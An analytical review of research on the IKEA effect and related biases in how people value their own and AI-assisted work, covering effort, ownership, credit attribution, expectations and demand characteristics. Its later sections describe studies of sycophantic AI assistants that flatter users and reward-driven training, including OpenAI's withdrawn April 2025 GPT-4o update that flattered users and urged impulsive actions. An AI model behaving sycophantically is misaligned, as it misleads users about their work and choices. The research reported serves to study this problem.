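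### Effort as a sign of quality

People also use effort as a clue to quality, which Kruger and colleagues named the effort heuristic in 2004. It differs from effort justification because it applies equally to other people's work. A gallery visitor may think more highly of a painting after learning that it took a year to make, although she has no effort of her own to justify.

The evidence for the effort heuristic is mixed. FORRT's *The effort heuristic*, an entry in a database of replication studies, lists a 2023 attempt by Ziano and colleagues to repeat two of the original experiments. One replicated, while the other failed at first and gave mixed results in a revised version. *Of great art and untalented artists* (Cho and Schwarz, 2008) found that what people conclude from effort depends on whether they are thinking of good art as taking effort or talent. *The effort heuristic in little-c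 evaluations*, by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, reports an "effort-derogation effect" for everyday drawings by ordinary people, which suggests that signs of hard work can count against an amateur.

Even where the heuristic holds, it makes a maker's judgment differ from an outsider's only if the maker knows more about the effort. The video in Walasek and colleagues' experiments helps test this because it showed viewers how much work the kit took. Owners of the science kit valued it a little more if they watched the video, but much more if they built the kit. In the butterfly experiment, all the non-builders watched the video, and owners who had built the kit still asked for more money. Knowing about the effort therefore explains little of the effect for simple kits. It could matter more for a report or a program, where readers usually have no idea how long the work took.

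### Whether the effect is a mistake

Calling the IKEA effect a bias implies that makers get something wrong. The argument is that a box someone assembled is the same product as a ready-made one. If identical products must be worth the same to the same person, then someone who pays more for the box she assembled pays too much.

Identical products can be worth different amounts to the same person. Most people would not swap their wedding ring for an identical one, and someone can enjoy a box more because she built it. If the pride of having built it is worth an extra 30 cents to her, she is right to bid 30 cents more.

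Enjoyment of the work is a harder case. In *Why Customers Value Mass-customized Products*, Franke and Schreier (2010) asked 186 people to design a scarf and then make a binding bid for it. The bids depended partly on how well people expected the scarf to suit them and partly on how much they had enjoyed designing it. Franke and Schreier point out that this looks irrational, because the designers had already had the enjoyment and did not need to buy the scarf to get it. But a scarf can be worth more to its owner because it reminds her of a pleasant afternoon. She would be making a mistake only if she took the pleasure of designing the scarf for a quality of the scarf itself, and her bid would be the same either way.

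Arielli notes in an essay on AI art that critics have admired artists both for making difficult things look effortless and for their struggle. If effort is part of a painting's value, someone who values the painting more after hearing how long it took has not misjudged it. This is much harder to argue for a cover letter, because the employer gains nothing from how long it took to write.

A maker is mistaken if she thinks her work is better than it is, or that other people will value it as much as she does. Bids alone can't show whether she believes either of these things. The T-shirt experiment suggests that some of the effect has nothing to do with beliefs about quality, since the students knew which design they were bidding on and had copied it themselves. Pelled's analysis also suggests this, since the studies in which making a product raised people's liking for it the most were not reliably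 the ones in which it raised the price the most.

The most direct evidence of mistaken beliefs is the small test in which 14 students folded cranes and expected others to bid about as much for them as they themselves had. Mochon and colleagues write that managers who stick with failing projects may truly come to believe their own ideas are more valuable, but their experiments measured bids and pride, not what people thought others would pay. Pelled's experiments with reassembled paragraphs asked about quality, and makers did not consistently rate the text higher than readers did.

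A better test would pay makers for accurately predicting the score a blind rater will give their work. A maker who knows that others won't share her attachment to the work would bid high for it but predict a modest score, while one who thinks the work is better would predict a high score. Researchers could also ask makers which of two products a stranger should get. Until someone runs tests like these on a large scale, there is good evidence that people get more value from things they made, but little evidence that they think those things are better.

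An otherwise harmless preference for one's own work can cause harm when the maker decides on behalf of others. Mochon and colleagues connect the IKEA effect to the "not invented here" syndrome, in which managers turn down good ideas from outside in favor of worse ones from their own organization. The company then gets the worse idea without the extra enjoyment a manager may take in her own.

### When a machine does much of the labor

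When a person makes something, putting in effort, getting a result that suits her and knowing how it was made usually go together. With generative AI, a user can get a product that suits her very well with little effort, and she may not know how the AI produced it. The explanations therefore predict different changes in how much she overvalues the result compared with an outsider.

| Explanation | Prediction when AI does most of the work | What could change the prediction |
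|---|---|---|
| Effort justification | Smaller effect, because there is little effort to justify | Hours of failed prompts and tedious corrections |
| Competence | Smaller effect, if the user gives the AI credit for the result | The user sees prompting and selecting as her own skill |
| Fit with taste | Same or larger effect, because the AI can tailor the result to her | She accepts a result that isn't what she had in mind |
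| Ownership | Smaller effect, because she controls and understands less of the result | She legally owns it, or it sounds like her |
| Effort heuristic | Little difference from outsiders, if everyone thinks AI work is effortless | She knows about hours of work that outsiders can't see |

Outsiders' ratings may change too. In experiments by Bellaiche, people rated artworks lower when a label said AI had made them, and how much lower they rated them on liking and beauty depended on how much effort they thought had gone into the work. If a user spends an afternoon refining an AI image and viewers see only the label, the gap between her rating and theirs could grow even if she doesn't overvalue the image.

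Suppose one person gets a poster from a single prompt and another gets an equally suitable one after forty. If effort justification is the main cause, the person who wrote forty prompts should overvalue the poster more, especially if the work was frustrating. If fit is the main cause, both should value their posters about equally. If a feeling of competence is the main cause, the second person's rating should depend on how she felt about writing the forty prompts. She may be proud of the poster if she thinks she gradually steered the AI to a good result, but if she thinks a more skilled user would have needed only three prompts, she may like it less than the first person likes theirs.

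## What happens when AI does part of the work

Researchers have tested the IKEA effect directly with generative AI in at least two experiments and found it in both. *The Influence of Effort on the Perceived Value of Generative AI* (Mehler, Ellenrieder and Buxmann, 2024) reports an online image-creation experiment with 174 people in Germany. Participants valued images more when a person had put more effort into making them with the AI.

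Nemeth and Czuprak (2025), in *The IKEA effect in human-AI collaboration*, ran a randomized trial using text written with ChatGPT and included every factor that earlier research had linked to the effect. Participants who helped make a text got one they preferred and would have paid more for it. They were also more satisfied with ChatGPT and would have paid more for the application. The extra value people give their own work can therefore extend to the tool, which is a problem for anyone who judges a tool by user satisfaction.

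Nemeth and Czuprak's trial combined all the known triggers of the IKEA effect and shows that the effect can occur with AI-assisted text. They go too far in writing that they have refuted earlier studies in which researchers found no effect for generated text, because researchers who left out some of the triggers may still have been right to find nothing. The trial also can't show which trigger mattered.

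### Effort can also improve the result

People who put more work into a session with an AI often get a better result, so a link between effort and ratings doesn't prove bias. In *CoQuest*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) built a program in which a language model proposes research questions and the user steers it with written feedback. Twenty human-computer interaction researchers used it to produce 504 questions, and rated at least six per task while they worked. Each new question built on an earlier one, and users tended to rate questions further down the chain higher. Depth in the chain correlated with ratings of novelty (0.41), surprise (0.24) and value (0.22).

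The users may have liked the later questions because they had worked longer on them, but the later questions may also have been better. One participant found the first question vague, asked for more detail, and thought the next ones were more specific. Participants also chose which questions to build on and which to rate, so a late question was usually based on one they already liked. Later questions didn't always take more work, either. In one version of the program, a single click produced three questions in a row, each based on the last. Ratings also seemed to drop from about the ninth step, when the questions became repetitive, even though users had put in the most work by then.

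A link between longer feedback and higher ratings would be just as ambiguous, because longer feedback gives the model more to work with. To separate improvement from bias, researchers need uninvolved people to rate the same outputs blind. Suppose people who spend an hour on a draft with an AI rate it 0.8 points higher than people who spend ten minutes rate theirs. If blind outsiders also rate the hour-long drafts 0.5 points higher, the extra work improved the drafts by about 0.5 points, and attachment can explain only the remaining 0.3. Some of that 0.3 may also be deserved, because an hour of steering can make a draft suit its author in ways an outsider wouldn't notice. In CoQuest, only the participants rated the questions, so their ratings can't be divided this way.

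Liu and colleagues also found that people can rate one design higher for the experience of using it and another higher for its output. Participants felt more creative when the program offered three alternative questions side by side than when it produced questions in a chain (3.78 against 3.18 out of 5). But when judging the questions one at a time, they rated those from the chain as more novel (3.78 against 3.28).

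### How people divide the credit

People who work with AI judge both the result and how much of it is theirs. *Acceptability lies in the eye of the beholder* (2024) reports nine studies, seven of them preregistered, with 4,498 people in total. Participants credited themselves with a larger share of work produced with ChatGPT than they credited other people who had also used it. This seems to be because people think they mostly use AI for inspiration, while others use it to hand off the work. They also thought using it was more acceptable for themselves than for others.

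Some of this gap could be reasonable. A writer remembers the ideas she had before she opened ChatGPT and the suggestions she rejected, but she knows much less about how a colleague worked. Still, people's judgments of themselves and of their colleagues can't both be right on average. Suppose everyone in an office takes credit for 60% of their own AI-assisted work but gives each colleague credit for only 40% of theirs. Both figures describe the same group's work, so they can't both be the true average.

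In the ResponseSource press release *New Research Reveals How Blind We Are to the Influence of AI*, the researchers describe the gap between people's judgments of themselves and of others as a sign of bias and blindness to AI's influence. The gap alone can't establish that, because people could be right about their own share and too harsh on everyone else. The researchers would need an independent record of who contributed what.

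When people write with AI, researchers can check their estimates of its share of the text by counting words. *Write the bad first draft yourself*, a training module that summarizes recent research, describes a 2026 experiment by Gero and colleagues in which 253 people wrote a short argumentative essay. Those who planned the essay themselves, gave the outline to an AI and edited its draft attributed 56.9% of the text and 26.9% of the ideas to the AI. People who edited AI drafts kept about nine in ten of the AI's five-word sequences, so 56.9% looks low. If the planners kept about that much, they would have had to add roughly two-thirds of the draft's length in their own words for that figure to be right. They may instead have counted sentences that followed their outline as partly their own, which is a defensible way to assign credit but doesn't measure who wrote the words.

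### Editing an AI draft into one's own voice

People can also misjudge how much of the AI's style remains after they edit. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) asked 81 people to write texts for which personal style matters, such as wedding vows or an apology letter. Participants wrote some texts alone. For the others, they listed some details, an OpenAI model wrote a draft, and they spent at least two minutes editing it to sound like themselves. They then rated how well each text captured their style.

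Baumler and colleagues measured style with a model that turns each text into a list of numbers, trained so that texts by the same author end up close together. Editing moved the drafts about 0.55 standard deviations toward the participant's unassisted writing and about 0.41 away from the AI's style. The drafts moved more toward the participant's own style than toward other participants' styles, so people weren't just removing obvious signs of AI. But the edited drafts were still 1.43 standard deviations closer to the AI's style than to the participant's own. They were also more similar to other people's edited drafts than to the participant's unassisted writing.

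The participants rated their edited drafts as no less representative of their style than the texts they had written alone. The difference was 0.01 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.17 to 0.19, so even a modest difference is unlikely. Their ratings correlated only weakly with the style measurements (0.24). Baumler and colleagues had preregistered the main style measurements, but the comparison of ratings for edited and unassisted texts was exploratory and needs repeating.

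The writers weren't necessarily wrong, because the model picks up statistical regularities, and a person may not care about most of them when she says that a eulogy sounds like her. Baumler and colleagues had few unassisted texts for comparison, all from different tasks, and they think they may have underestimated how much of each person's style the edited drafts contained. They did not show the texts to readers, so nobody knows whether the recipient of an apology would have noticed the AI. "It sounds like me" is weak evidence that a writer has removed most of the AI's style, though it is good evidence that she is content with the text.

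When Baumler and colleagues asked participants how they would prefer to write such texts in future, 58 chose to edit an AI draft, 20 chose to write alone, and 3 chose to use the AI's text unedited.

### Work that people value less because AI helped

*Made in the Image of the Creator?* (Carson, Hanel and Van Tilburg, 2026) reports three studies in which people rated AI-assisted work much less favorably than work people had made alone. The 651 participants, from the United States and Britain, were asked to think of one creative work of each kind and rate both. Most of the works were writing or visual design.

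| Rating (1–7) | Study | Made alone | Made with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connection between the work and oneself | 1 (201 people) | 5.77 | 4.45 |
| Creativity of the work | 1 | 5.40 | 4.48 |
| Effort the work took | 2 (250 people) | 5.39 | 3.86 |
| Quality of the work | 2 | 5.38 | 4.92 |
| Quality of the work | 3 (200 people) | 5.79 | 5.34 |

The gaps in connection and creativity were about the same in the second study. The gap in quality was much smaller, a little under half a point in both studies that measured it. People also felt somewhat more guilt, shame and disgust about AI-assisted work, but these ratings were below 2 out of 7 in the second study.

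AI-assisted work takes less effort, so people may rate it lower because they have less effort to justify, not because AI was involved. Carson and colleagues tested this explanation, called effort justification, in their second study. They used a statistical model to estimate how large each gap in ratings would be if people had put equal effort into both works. The gaps in authenticity, connection, love for the work and uniqueness remained, and they concluded that they had ruled out effort justification.

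The study's results on connection support its conclusion better than its results on quality do. Once the statistical model accounted for effort, the gap in perceived quality between AI-assisted and unaided work disappeared. The gap in perceived value reversed, with people thinking an AI-assisted work was worth more than an unaided one that took the same effort. Evaluators ask about quality far more often than about connection, and the quality results agree well with the IKEA effect.

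The test is also weaker than an experiment that varies effort. It was exploratory, and it relied on people's memory of how hard they had worked, which may depend on how much they like the result. People also chose which works to describe, so someone might describe a quilt that took her all winter as her unaided work and a birthday card as her AI-assisted one. In the second study, 59 people chose a craft, hobby or DIY project as their unaided work, and 25 did so for their AI-assisted work.

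No outsiders judged the works, so we can't tell which ratings were more accurate. The AI-assisted works may have been worse, or people may have overrated what they made alone. Carson and colleagues raise the second possibility because creators rated the authenticity of their unaided work near the top of the scale. They also suggest that creators may share the general prejudice against AI art and rate their own AI-assisted work lower because of it.

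### Less ownership, similar quality

In other experiments, people felt much less ownership of AI-assisted work but rated its quality about the same. Guo, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2024), in *Exploring the Impact of AI Value Alignment in Collaborative Ideation*, had 180 people brainstorm solutions to practical problems, once alone and once with a GPT-4 assistant. Some assistants had instructions to take a side, for example for or against automation, and others to stay neutral. People rated their ownership of the idea at 3.87 out of 5 when they worked alone and at 2.59 to 2.98 with an assistant, depending on whether the assistant shared their views.

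Participants rated the quality of their ideas about the same with or without an assistant. The ratings averaged 3.62 alone and between 3.60 and 3.91 with an assistant, and the differences were not significant. One participant found it easier to think with the assistant but was less proud of the answer. Guo and colleagues used GPT-4 to score which side each idea leaned toward, and the ideas tended to lean the same way as the assistant. How much influence people felt was unrelated to how far the assistant had moved their answers. The study had no outside ratings of quality, so it's unclear whether the ideas were equally good.

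In *Partnering with Generative AI*, Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel (2026) asked 486 people to invent new uses for car parts such as cameras and sensors, and randomly assigned them to work alone or with GPT-4.1 in one of four ways. The AI either rewrote a short idea into a full one, offered suggestions, asked questions that prompted people to develop their idea, or acted as an ordinary chatbot. Four outside raters with experience in the innovation department of a car manufacturer then rated each idea for originality and usefulness.

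| How people worked | Experts' rating of the idea | Ownership (1–7) | Feeling of being good at the task (1–7) | Workload (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 2.68 | 6.11 | 4.79 | 57 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 2.70 | 4.99 | 4.68 | 50 |
| AI rewrote the idea | 3.11 | 5.03 | 4.63 | 41 |
| AI offered suggestions | 2.78 | 5.24 | 4.70 | 58 |
| AI asked questions | 2.96 | 5.71 | 5.09 | 60 |

Experts gave their highest ratings to the ideas that the AI had rewritten, about 0.55 standard deviations above those of people who worked alone. People whose ideas the AI rewrote felt about a point less ownership than people who worked alone, and felt no better at the task. Those feelings were arguably accurate, since the AI had done most of the improving. In a sample of conversations, 90% of these participants accepted the rewritten idea without adding anything. People whom the AI asked questions also produced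 better ideas than people who worked alone, and they kept most of their sense of ownership.

A low ownership rating can be useful information even when the work is good. *Write the bad first draft yourself* describes an experiment by Chi and colleagues in which people either wrote personal goals or retyped goals that an AI had written from their own reflections. The AI's goals were much better by the researchers' measures. Two weeks later, 72.8% of the people who wrote their own goals had acted on at least two of them, compared with 46.6% of those who got the AI's. Ownership accounted for about a third of this difference, and goal quality did not explain why people felt less ownership. Choosing goals by quality scores alone would have favored the ones people were less likely to act on.

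### How much the person did, and whether the result feels like theirs

Much of the apparent conflict between these findings comes from the studies' different comparisons. Mehler and colleagues compared more effort with less effort in work that involved AI, while Carson and colleagues compared AI-assisted work with unaided work. Both results are consistent with what the IKEA effect predicts, which is that people value work most when they made it alone, somewhat less when they made it with an AI, and least when they contributed little or only watched.

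Several experiments show that people feel more ownership when they contribute more. *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025) cites one in which writers felt less ownership when the AI acted as the writer than when it acted as an editor, and another in which AI suggestions of whole paragraphs reduced ownership more than suggestions of sentences. In an experiment by Lee and colleagues with 269 professionals, described in *Write the bad first draft yourself*, people who copied and pasted an AI's text felt much less ownership than people who worked without AI. People who wrote a draft and then refined it with AI felt about as much ownership as those who worked without AI.

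Effort alone doesn't explain these differences. In Maier and colleagues' experiment, people found the AI's suggestions almost as demanding as its questions, but the suggestions did not reliably increase ownership compared with an ordinary chatbot. Across all participants, workload explained only 3% of the variation in ownership. In a second experiment, 640 people invented products for students, and a new version had people choose among the AI's suggestions over two rounds. These participants felt about 0.8 standard deviations less ownership than people whose idea the AI had rewritten in one step. They had taken more steps, but they mostly chose from what the AI offered.

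In interviews for *Who Shaped What?* (2026), people who had edited images with an AI didn't always feel that the parts they had worked hard on were theirs. One participant who had to keep redirecting the AI's suggestions for a street said they had done "the heavy lifting," and counted the effort as their own contribution. Another went back and forth many times over a road, gave up, accepted the AI's version, and thought of the road as mostly the AI's. A third said their effort "did not converge." Someone who had spent time exploring alternatives for a building still credited the AI, because the idea for the building hadn't been theirs.

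This resembles what Norton and colleagues found with boxes and Lego, where effort raised people's bids much more clearly when they finished the object and kept it intact. An AI program always delivers something finished, so the question is whether the user feels that she finished it herself. The findings best fit the idea that people value an AI-assisted result as their own work when they contributed a lot and their contribution led to the final version. Fifty failed prompts should add little to how much a user values the result if she then settles for whatever comes next.

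The evidence that people's sense of ownership rises with how much they contribute is stronger than the evidence that it rises with how much they add to the AI's contribution. Experiments on several kinds of task have randomly varied how much people contribute, and ownership usually rose with the contribution. The cause is unclear. In *Writing with AI Lowers Psychological Ownership, but Longer Prompts Can Help*, people who wrote longer prompts said they thought harder about them and often added plot details. Their prompts also had more in common with the finished story, so ownership could have risen because they worked harder or because more of their own material was in the text. Maier and colleagues coded a sample of conversations for how much each person had added to the AI's contribution and found no reliable link with ownership, but the sample was small.

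It is plausible that people must feel they finished the result, but no experiment here varied that feeling while holding the amount of work constant. The idea rests on a few interviews, the comparison with physical products, and the low sense of ownership in people who chose among the AI's suggestions.

Feeling ownership also doesn't determine how satisfied people are. In *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* (2024), people who only reviewed and accepted an AI's ideas and output felt less ownership and were dissatisfied. But Lee and colleagues' copy-and-paste group reported the highest satisfaction of the three groups right after the task, and the lowest after a later task done without AI. The ease of the work may explain that early satisfaction, as it may for Zhang and colleagues' writers, so satisfaction can rise for reasons unrelated to the IKEA effect.

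The evidence is weakest on whether contributing more makes people overrate the quality of AI-assisted work. Maier and colleagues collected outside ratings of quality but didn't ask participants to rate the quality of their own ideas, while Guo and colleagues collected only participants' ratings. To test for this effect, researchers would need both kinds of ratings for the same outputs and would have to randomly vary how much each person contributed.

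## Expectations, flattery and the wish to please

People can also misjudge AI-assisted work for reasons that have little to do with how much of it they did. They may have heard beforehand that the tool is excellent, they may know that the person asking for their opinion built it, or the assistant may have told them their draft is wonderful. Any of these can change a person's rating even if they only typed one request and accepted the answer.

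### What people heard about the model beforehand

Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, tested whether a description of a model still affects people's opinions after they have used it. They gave each of 162 US online workers one of six language models. The six were a weak, a middling and a strong model, judging by public rankings, from each of OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude families. Before starting, participants saw a page with a model's name, release year, and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. For a third of the participants, the page described the model they were about to use. Another third saw a description of a stronger model from the same family, such as GPT-5 when they were using GPT-3.5, and the rest saw a description of a weaker one.

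Everyone then did three tasks with the model. They tried to generate an image that matched a target, wrote a message to a recruiter about a sales job, and made up funny phrases that sets of letters could stand for. Before and after the tasks, they rated the model's usefulness and ease of use on a five-point scale and its intelligence on a seven-point scale. The ratings before the tasks were in line with what the page had said.

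| What the page did | Expected usefulness and ease of use (1–5) | Expected intelligence (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated the model | 4.21 | 5.46 |
| Described it correctly | 4.05 | 5.33 |
| Understated it | 3.96 | 4.79 |

The overstated and understated groups differed by 0.43 standard deviations in their ratings of usefulness and 0.66 in their ratings of intelligence. According to the paper's description of the procedure, participants answered the first questionnaire before seeing the page, in which case the page could not have caused these gaps. This is probably an error in the write-up, because Morabito and colleagues treat the page as the cause everywhere else, and chance would rarely produce such a large gap in intelligence ratings between randomly assigned groups.

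After the tasks, people who had seen an overstated description lowered their ratings, and people who had seen an understated one raised theirs. The further the description was from the truth, the more they adjusted. The gap between the groups narrowed, but people who had seen an overstated description still rated their model higher, even though they were using worse models on average. Two-thirds of them had the weakest model in the family, while two-thirds of those with an understated description had the strongest. The paper's main text doesn't give the size of the remaining gap or test it, so it is hard to say how much the descriptions still mattered by the end.

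The quality of what people made depended on the model they actually used. Each step up in the model, from weak to middling to strong, raised the score of the finished work by 0.44 standard deviations. Each step in its description, from understated to accurate to overstated, raised the score by 0.14, which could easily be chance. The description may still have had a modest effect, since the reported statistics are compatible with anything from about −0.1 to 0.4.

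Morabito and colleagues also looked for what predicted the change in each person's opinion of the model. They converted all the measures to standard deviations, so a coefficient of 0.5 means people one standard deviation higher on the predictor changed their opinion by half a standard deviation more.

| Predictor | Change in rated usefulness and ease of use | Change in rated intelligence |
|---|---|---|
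| Model met or exceeded expectations | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Gain in confidence at the tasks | 0.47 | 0.36 |
| Quality of the finished work | −0.01 | 0.11 |

The first row is close to true by definition, because a person who reports that a model exceeded her expectations has more or less reported that her opinion of it went up. Morabito and colleagues reply that the two measures used different scales at different times, but both record the same person's opinion of the same session. The last row is more informative because the quality scores came from a different source.

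Those scores were noisy. GPT-5 assigned them, and some of the work it scored came from people using GPT-5. Three people also rated a sample of the same submissions. GPT-5's scores correlated with theirs at 0.301, and their scores correlated with one another at 0.298. So GPT-5 agreed with a human rater about as well as another human would, but people don't agree much on how funny an acronym is or how persuasive a message is. Agreement between GPT-5 and the human raters was better for work made with Claude models (0.483) than for work made with GPT models (0.179, which could be chance). Noisy scores make any link look weaker than it is. Even ignoring the noise, a sample of 162 is too small to rule out a link as strong as 0.27 between quality and the change in rated intelligence. The study is good evidence that expectations affected people's opinion of the model more than quality did, but it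 doesn't show that quality had no effect.

By contrast, higher expectations did not change the ratings people gave afterward in the placebo study in *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*. The tasks may explain the difference. People doing a pointing task can see how fast and accurate they are, and they soon rely on that instead of what they had heard. People writing acronyms have no such check, and that was the task where the descriptions most affected whether people thought the model had met their expectations. But the acronym task always came last, so the effect may instead have built up over the session.

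The description also changed how people worked. On the acronym task, people who thought the model was stronger than it was sent more messages, but shorter ones, and their submissions were about twice as close to the model's own wording. Those who expected a weak model wrote longer messages and treated it more as a partner. Expectations can therefore affect how much people contribute and so, presumably, how much they feel the result is theirs.

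### Pleasing the person who asks

Participants in Morabito and colleagues' study had to pass a three-question check on the page before they could start. This ensured that they had read it, but it may also have led them to think the researchers expected the page to matter. Psychologists use the term "demand characteristics", which Martin Orne introduced in 1959, for cues that reveal which answer the researcher hopes for. Orne argued that people who volunteer for a study usually want it to succeed, so they work out what it is about and try to supply useful results. A few instead try to disprove the hypothesis.

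Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2012), in *"Yours is Better!"*, measured how much this can matter when people evaluate technology. They interviewed 450 men in Bangalore, who were either students at an elite scientific institute or auto rickshaw drivers. In the first experiment, an interviewer played the same 21-second music video on two identical phones and asked which looked better, or whether they looked the same. She said she was trying to improve video players and that one phone used "my new player."

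Of 200 people, 103 preferred the interviewer's video, 41 preferred the other one, and 56 saw no difference, so people chose the interviewer's video 2.5 times as often as the other. The ratio was highest, at 35 to 7, when a foreign researcher interviewed rickshaw drivers through a translator. It was lowest, at 24 to 14, when a local researcher interviewed students, and that split could be due to chance.

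The second experiment made one of the videos visibly worse by cutting its resolution and halving its frame rate. Each row in the table is based on 50 people.

| Who watched | Interviewer's link to the worse video | Chose the worse video | Chose the better video | Saw no difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | None | 2% | 94% | 4% |
| Students | Foreign interviewer's own | 20% | 76% | 4% |
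| Drivers | None | 8% | 76% | 16% |
| Drivers | Local interviewer's own | 36% | 58% | 6% |
| Drivers | Foreign interviewer's own, with translator | 54% | 38% | 8% |

Dell and colleagues write that people preferred the interviewer's product even when it was obviously inferior. That is a little too strong, because the 54% and 38% in the last row are 27 and 19 people, so the difference could be chance. The rise from 8% to 54% is too large to be chance. If the foreign researcher had run only her own interviews, she could not have told that her player was worse.

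Wanting to please the foreign interviewer may not be the whole explanation. The script called the player new, and people may assume that new software is better whoever made it. But both interviewers read the same script, and drivers chose the worse video more often when it belonged to the foreigner. The difference between interviewers was barely significant (*p* = 0.049) and could be due to the foreigner's higher social status or to the presence of a translator.

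Politeness is harder to correct for because people often do not know they are being polite. Many participants carefully explained differences that did not exist. One student said the interviewer's video player had a better frame rate that reduced blur, although the two videos were identical. Dell and colleagues concluded that people seemed to really believe the interviewer's product was better and had found reasons for it. Asking people to explain their ratings is therefore a poor way to detect this bias, because a biased answer can be just as detailed as an accurate one.

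Their main advice is that interviewers should hide which product is theirs and ask about facts more than opinions. That is hard to do within a company. A manager who argued for buying an AI subscription and then asks her team how much it helps is in much the same position as the interviewer with the new player. The wording of Anthropic's staff survey, which METR criticized, also hinted at what the organization expected. The ratios from Bangalore probably don't carry over to an anonymous online form, where nobody is waiting for an answer, but they are a reason to distrust praise given to a tool's maker in person.

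### Assistants that praise the user's work

An AI assistant can also influence its own ratings through sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with users, flatter them, and avoid criticizing them. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) measured sycophancy in OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. The model gave feedback on arguments, mathematical work and poems, with and without a remark from the user about the work, and GPT-4o judged which feedback was more positive. The table gives the percentage of comparisons, excluding ties, in which the feedback given with the remark was more positive. If remarks made no difference, the figure would be about 50%.

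| User's remark about the work | Ordinary assistant | Assistant instructed to put accuracy first |
|---|---|---|
| "I really like" | 94.7% | 65.2% |
| "I wrote" | 79.5% | 64.4% |
| "I did not write" | 45.6% | 48.0% |
| "I really dislike" | 2.2% | 7.1% |

If a writer tells an AI assistant that she likes her draft, the assistant will nearly always review it more warmly than if she had said nothing. If she then reports that the assistant liked it too, she is mostly passing on her own opinion. The instruction to put accuracy first reduced this effect on reviews a lot but did not remove it.

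People also rate assistants higher for agreeing with them. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on conflicts between people, with 2,405 participants in total. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model that either took their side or disapproved of what they had done. Those whose side it took rated its answers 0.46 points higher on a seven-point scale. Across the three experiments, the increase was between 9% and 15%. People who got the agreeable model also trusted it more, were more willing to use it again, and were more convinced that they had been right. Many of them called it "objective" or "fair," so people evidently don't notice that they are rewarding agreement.

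People show the same preference in politics. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje and colleagues ran three experiments with 3,285 people and found that participants preferred chatbots that validated their views. According to PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*, people's enjoyment came from the validation.

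Cheng and colleagues compared only approval with disapproval, because people often took "neutral" answers as approval, so their results don't show whether more flattery keeps raising ratings. Two studies with more levels of flattery suggest that ratings soon stop rising. Naveed and Fain had 200 people discuss policy questions, such as a four-day work week, with one of four versions of the same model. The version instructed to put accuracy first scored lower than the ordinary one on respect (by 0.78 points out of 5), satisfaction (0.64) and trust (0.52). Two versions instructed to be more flattering than usual scored no better than the ordinary one. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), people rated answers to personal and workplace conflicts at five levels, from critical to extremely flattering. Neutral or affirming answers were rated higher than critical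 or sycophantic ones.

The bias seems to be mainly a penalty for criticism. An ordinary assistant is already agreeable enough to avoid it, and a more candid one will look worse in any comparison based on users' ratings. It isn't clear how much of the penalty is for disagreement itself, because Naveed and Fain's instructions changed the assistant's tone as well as its honesty. An assistant that disagreed more warmly might have been penalized less.

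A high rating for a flattering assistant can also be fair. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, reports five studies with 3,075 people, in which sycophantic AI immediately gave users emotional support and boosted their self-esteem. Someone who wanted comfort and got it has good reason to be satisfied. But her rating is poor evidence about whether the advice was sound, and it can't reflect the later effect on her relationships, when interacting with other people feels more effortful and less satisfying.

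There is less evidence on whether praise makes people overrate their own drafts. In Naveed and Fain's second study, 198 people each wrote two emails, such as a complaint about the wrong headphones, and got feedback from one of the four versions at least twice before revising. A model judge that didn't know which version they had used scored the emails from 0 to 5. The emails improved by about 0.3 points on average, and the final scores under the other three versions were within 0.05 points of those under the ordinary assistant. The study therefore detected no effect of candid feedback on the emails' quality, though the emails may have been too easy to show a difference. Naveed and Fain report people's opinions of the assistant for the policy discussions and writing quality for the emails, so they can't compare the two for the same people.

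The closest evidence comes from *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), an experiment with 557 people in which sycophantic feedback made participants more confident in their own answers without bringing them closer to the truth. Praise for a draft probably has a similar effect, but none of these studies compared praised writers' ratings of their drafts with those of blind raters. The effect may not last. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), some users who realized that their confidence rested on flattery lost motivation and began to doubt their work. A writer might therefore rate an unchanged draft high one week and low the next.

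### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

If users reward agreement and a company trains its models on users' ratings, the models should become more agreeable. OpenAI has said it thinks this happened with its April 2025 update to GPT-4o. ChatGPT users can mark an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which is a brief rating of a conversation they took part in. For the update, OpenAI added these marks to the signals it used in reinforcement learning, where the model writes several answers to a prompt, the signals score them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

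OpenAI finished releasing the GPT-4o update on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the update flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback."

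The thumbs data was probably not the only cause. The update combined several changes, including better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, and each had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. The company did not report an experiment that removed only the thumbs data, so how much that data contributed is an informed guess.

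Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, but none of the ones it used to decide whether to release the new version measured sycophancy. OpenAI also gave that version to a small group of users and compared their thumbs ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users. The small group seemed to like it.

Companies call this an A/B test. Assigning users to the versions at random can't remove a bias that one of the versions creates. If flattery makes users rate a little more generously, only the flattering version benefits, so testing more users would not have helped. The test also relied partly on the same kind of feedback used in training, so it was poorly suited to catching a fault that the feedback had encouraged.

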